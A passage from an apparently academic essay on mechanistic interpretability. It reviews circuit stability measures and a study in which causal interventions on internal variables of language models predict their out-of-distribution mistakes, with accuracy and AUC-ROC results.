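*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists several ways in which two mechanisms can be the same. They may have the same function, occupy similar positions, develop at the same time in training, relate similarly to other components, or have a similar geometry. Trott intended the list for comparing models, but it also helps in comparing contexts. The heads behind function vectors keep their position and much of their function across formats, while their geometry changes. The copying circuits keep their function while their connections vary. Function is what matters for Woodward's criterion, because the criterion concerns what happens to the output when we intervene.

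### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scores every connection in a model by the average change in performance when that connection is disabled, rather than choosing which connections belong to a circuit. To compare two parts of a task, Sun ranks the connections by their scores on each part and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A model's circuit stability is the average correlation between parts of the task. If the task can be divided in several ways, Sun uses the division with the lowest average.

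In one experiment, Gemma-2-2b added two numbers of one to eight digits each, giving 64 combinations of lengths. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, these combinations fell into roughly five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those with the longer number second. The model's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20%. A general method of addition would treat 48,213 + 67 and 67 + 48,213 alike.

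A second experiment tested the model phi-1.5 on logical expressions. Adding parentheses to expressions that contain only "not", "True" and "False" doesn't affect the answer, but it significantly changed the ranking of connections and reduced performance by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The ranking changed for these too, but performance was steadier. Sun points out that more stability is therefore not always better. We want a model to respond the same way when only background conditions change, but not when the change affects the answer.

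The link between stability and accuracy is a correlation found in a few models and tasks. It might arise partly because importance scores are less reliable when a model often answers wrongly. Two different rankings can also correspond to the same algorithm. Sun considers this a strength of the measure, arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms is needlessly complex and likely to generalise less well. But the copying circuits differed even between repeated searches under the same conditions, so a difference between circuits doesn't by itself show that a model will generalise badly.

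### Predicting mistakes in unfamiliar conditions

If an internal variable explains a network's success on familiar inputs, it might also help predict when the network will fail on new ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. This appears to be the experiment on prices in foreign currencies that Geiger and colleagues cite to defend linear alignment maps.

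Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts with a simple causal model in which an input X determines a variable V, which determines the answer Y. The researchers use distributed alignment search on familiar inputs to find the part of the activations that stands for V. They call everything else in the activations the background, B. To predict whether the network's answer to a new input is correct, they then take these steps:

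1. Run the network on the new input, and store its answer and the value of V.
2. Run it on several familiar inputs that it answers correctly, each time overwriting V with the stored value.
3. Measure how often, or how strongly, the network gives the answer that this value of V should produce. In the simplest case, this is its own answer to the new input.

The average over familiar inputs estimates

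P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B)

We can apply this to the barometer networks, with the pressure unit as V. The new day has low pressure and a low reading, so both networks forecast a storm. We copy the pressure unit's value from that day into runs on familiar days, half of which had low pressure and a low reading. The pressure network forecasts a storm every time, so it scores 1. The dial network forecasts one only when the dial was already low, so it scores 0.5. A high score means V determines the answer regardless of the background.

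This method comes close to measuring invariance in Woodward's sense, since it sets V by intervention while the background varies. But the backgrounds all come from familiar inputs, so the method checks whether a value from an unfamiliar context has its usual effect in familiar ones. It doesn't set V to new values within the unfamiliar context. What counts as background also depends on the search. If the search finds only half of the activations that represent V, the other half counts as background.

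Huang and colleagues also tested value probing, a method that needs less compute. It trains a classifier to read the value of V from the activations the search found, and uses the classifier's confidence as the prediction. The confidence should be low if the activations lie between two values or far from all of them.

They compared these methods with the model's own confidence in its answer and with probes trained to recognise mistakes from other activations. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows one change of context for each of the five tasks, with the best result among the methods not based on causal variables.

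| Task | What changed | Model's accuracy | Best other method | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Choosing between two names | Language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Recalling facts | Examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
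| Following an instruction | Wording | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten changed conditions and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was much less reliable and did little better than guessing when names were in another language.

Locating the causal variable was not always enough to identify mistakes in a new context. On familiar prices, probes for mistakes scored 0.955 whether they read the causal variable or the last word of the prompt. With a new currency format, the scores fell to 0.693 for the causal variable and 0.627 for the last word. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 on the new format, so much of the improvement on this task came from the interventions themselves.

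The advantage was largest on the two tasks whose mechanisms researchers understood best. For the exam questions, which range from law to algebra, the causal model captured little more than the multiple-choice format. Somebody has to propose a causal model before the method can be used, and the method takes more computation as the number of familiar inputs grows. Huang and colleagues selected changes that noticeably reduced the model's accuracy and tested equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the scores don't measure how many false alarms the method would raise in ordinary use.

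On familiar inputs, variables with a higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted mistakes better, but some variables in early layers had an accuracy close to 1 and were still poor predictors. This is probably because the network computed them easily whether or not its final answer was correct. A variable can therefore cause the answer and remain intact in a new context even when the network makes a mistake in a later step.
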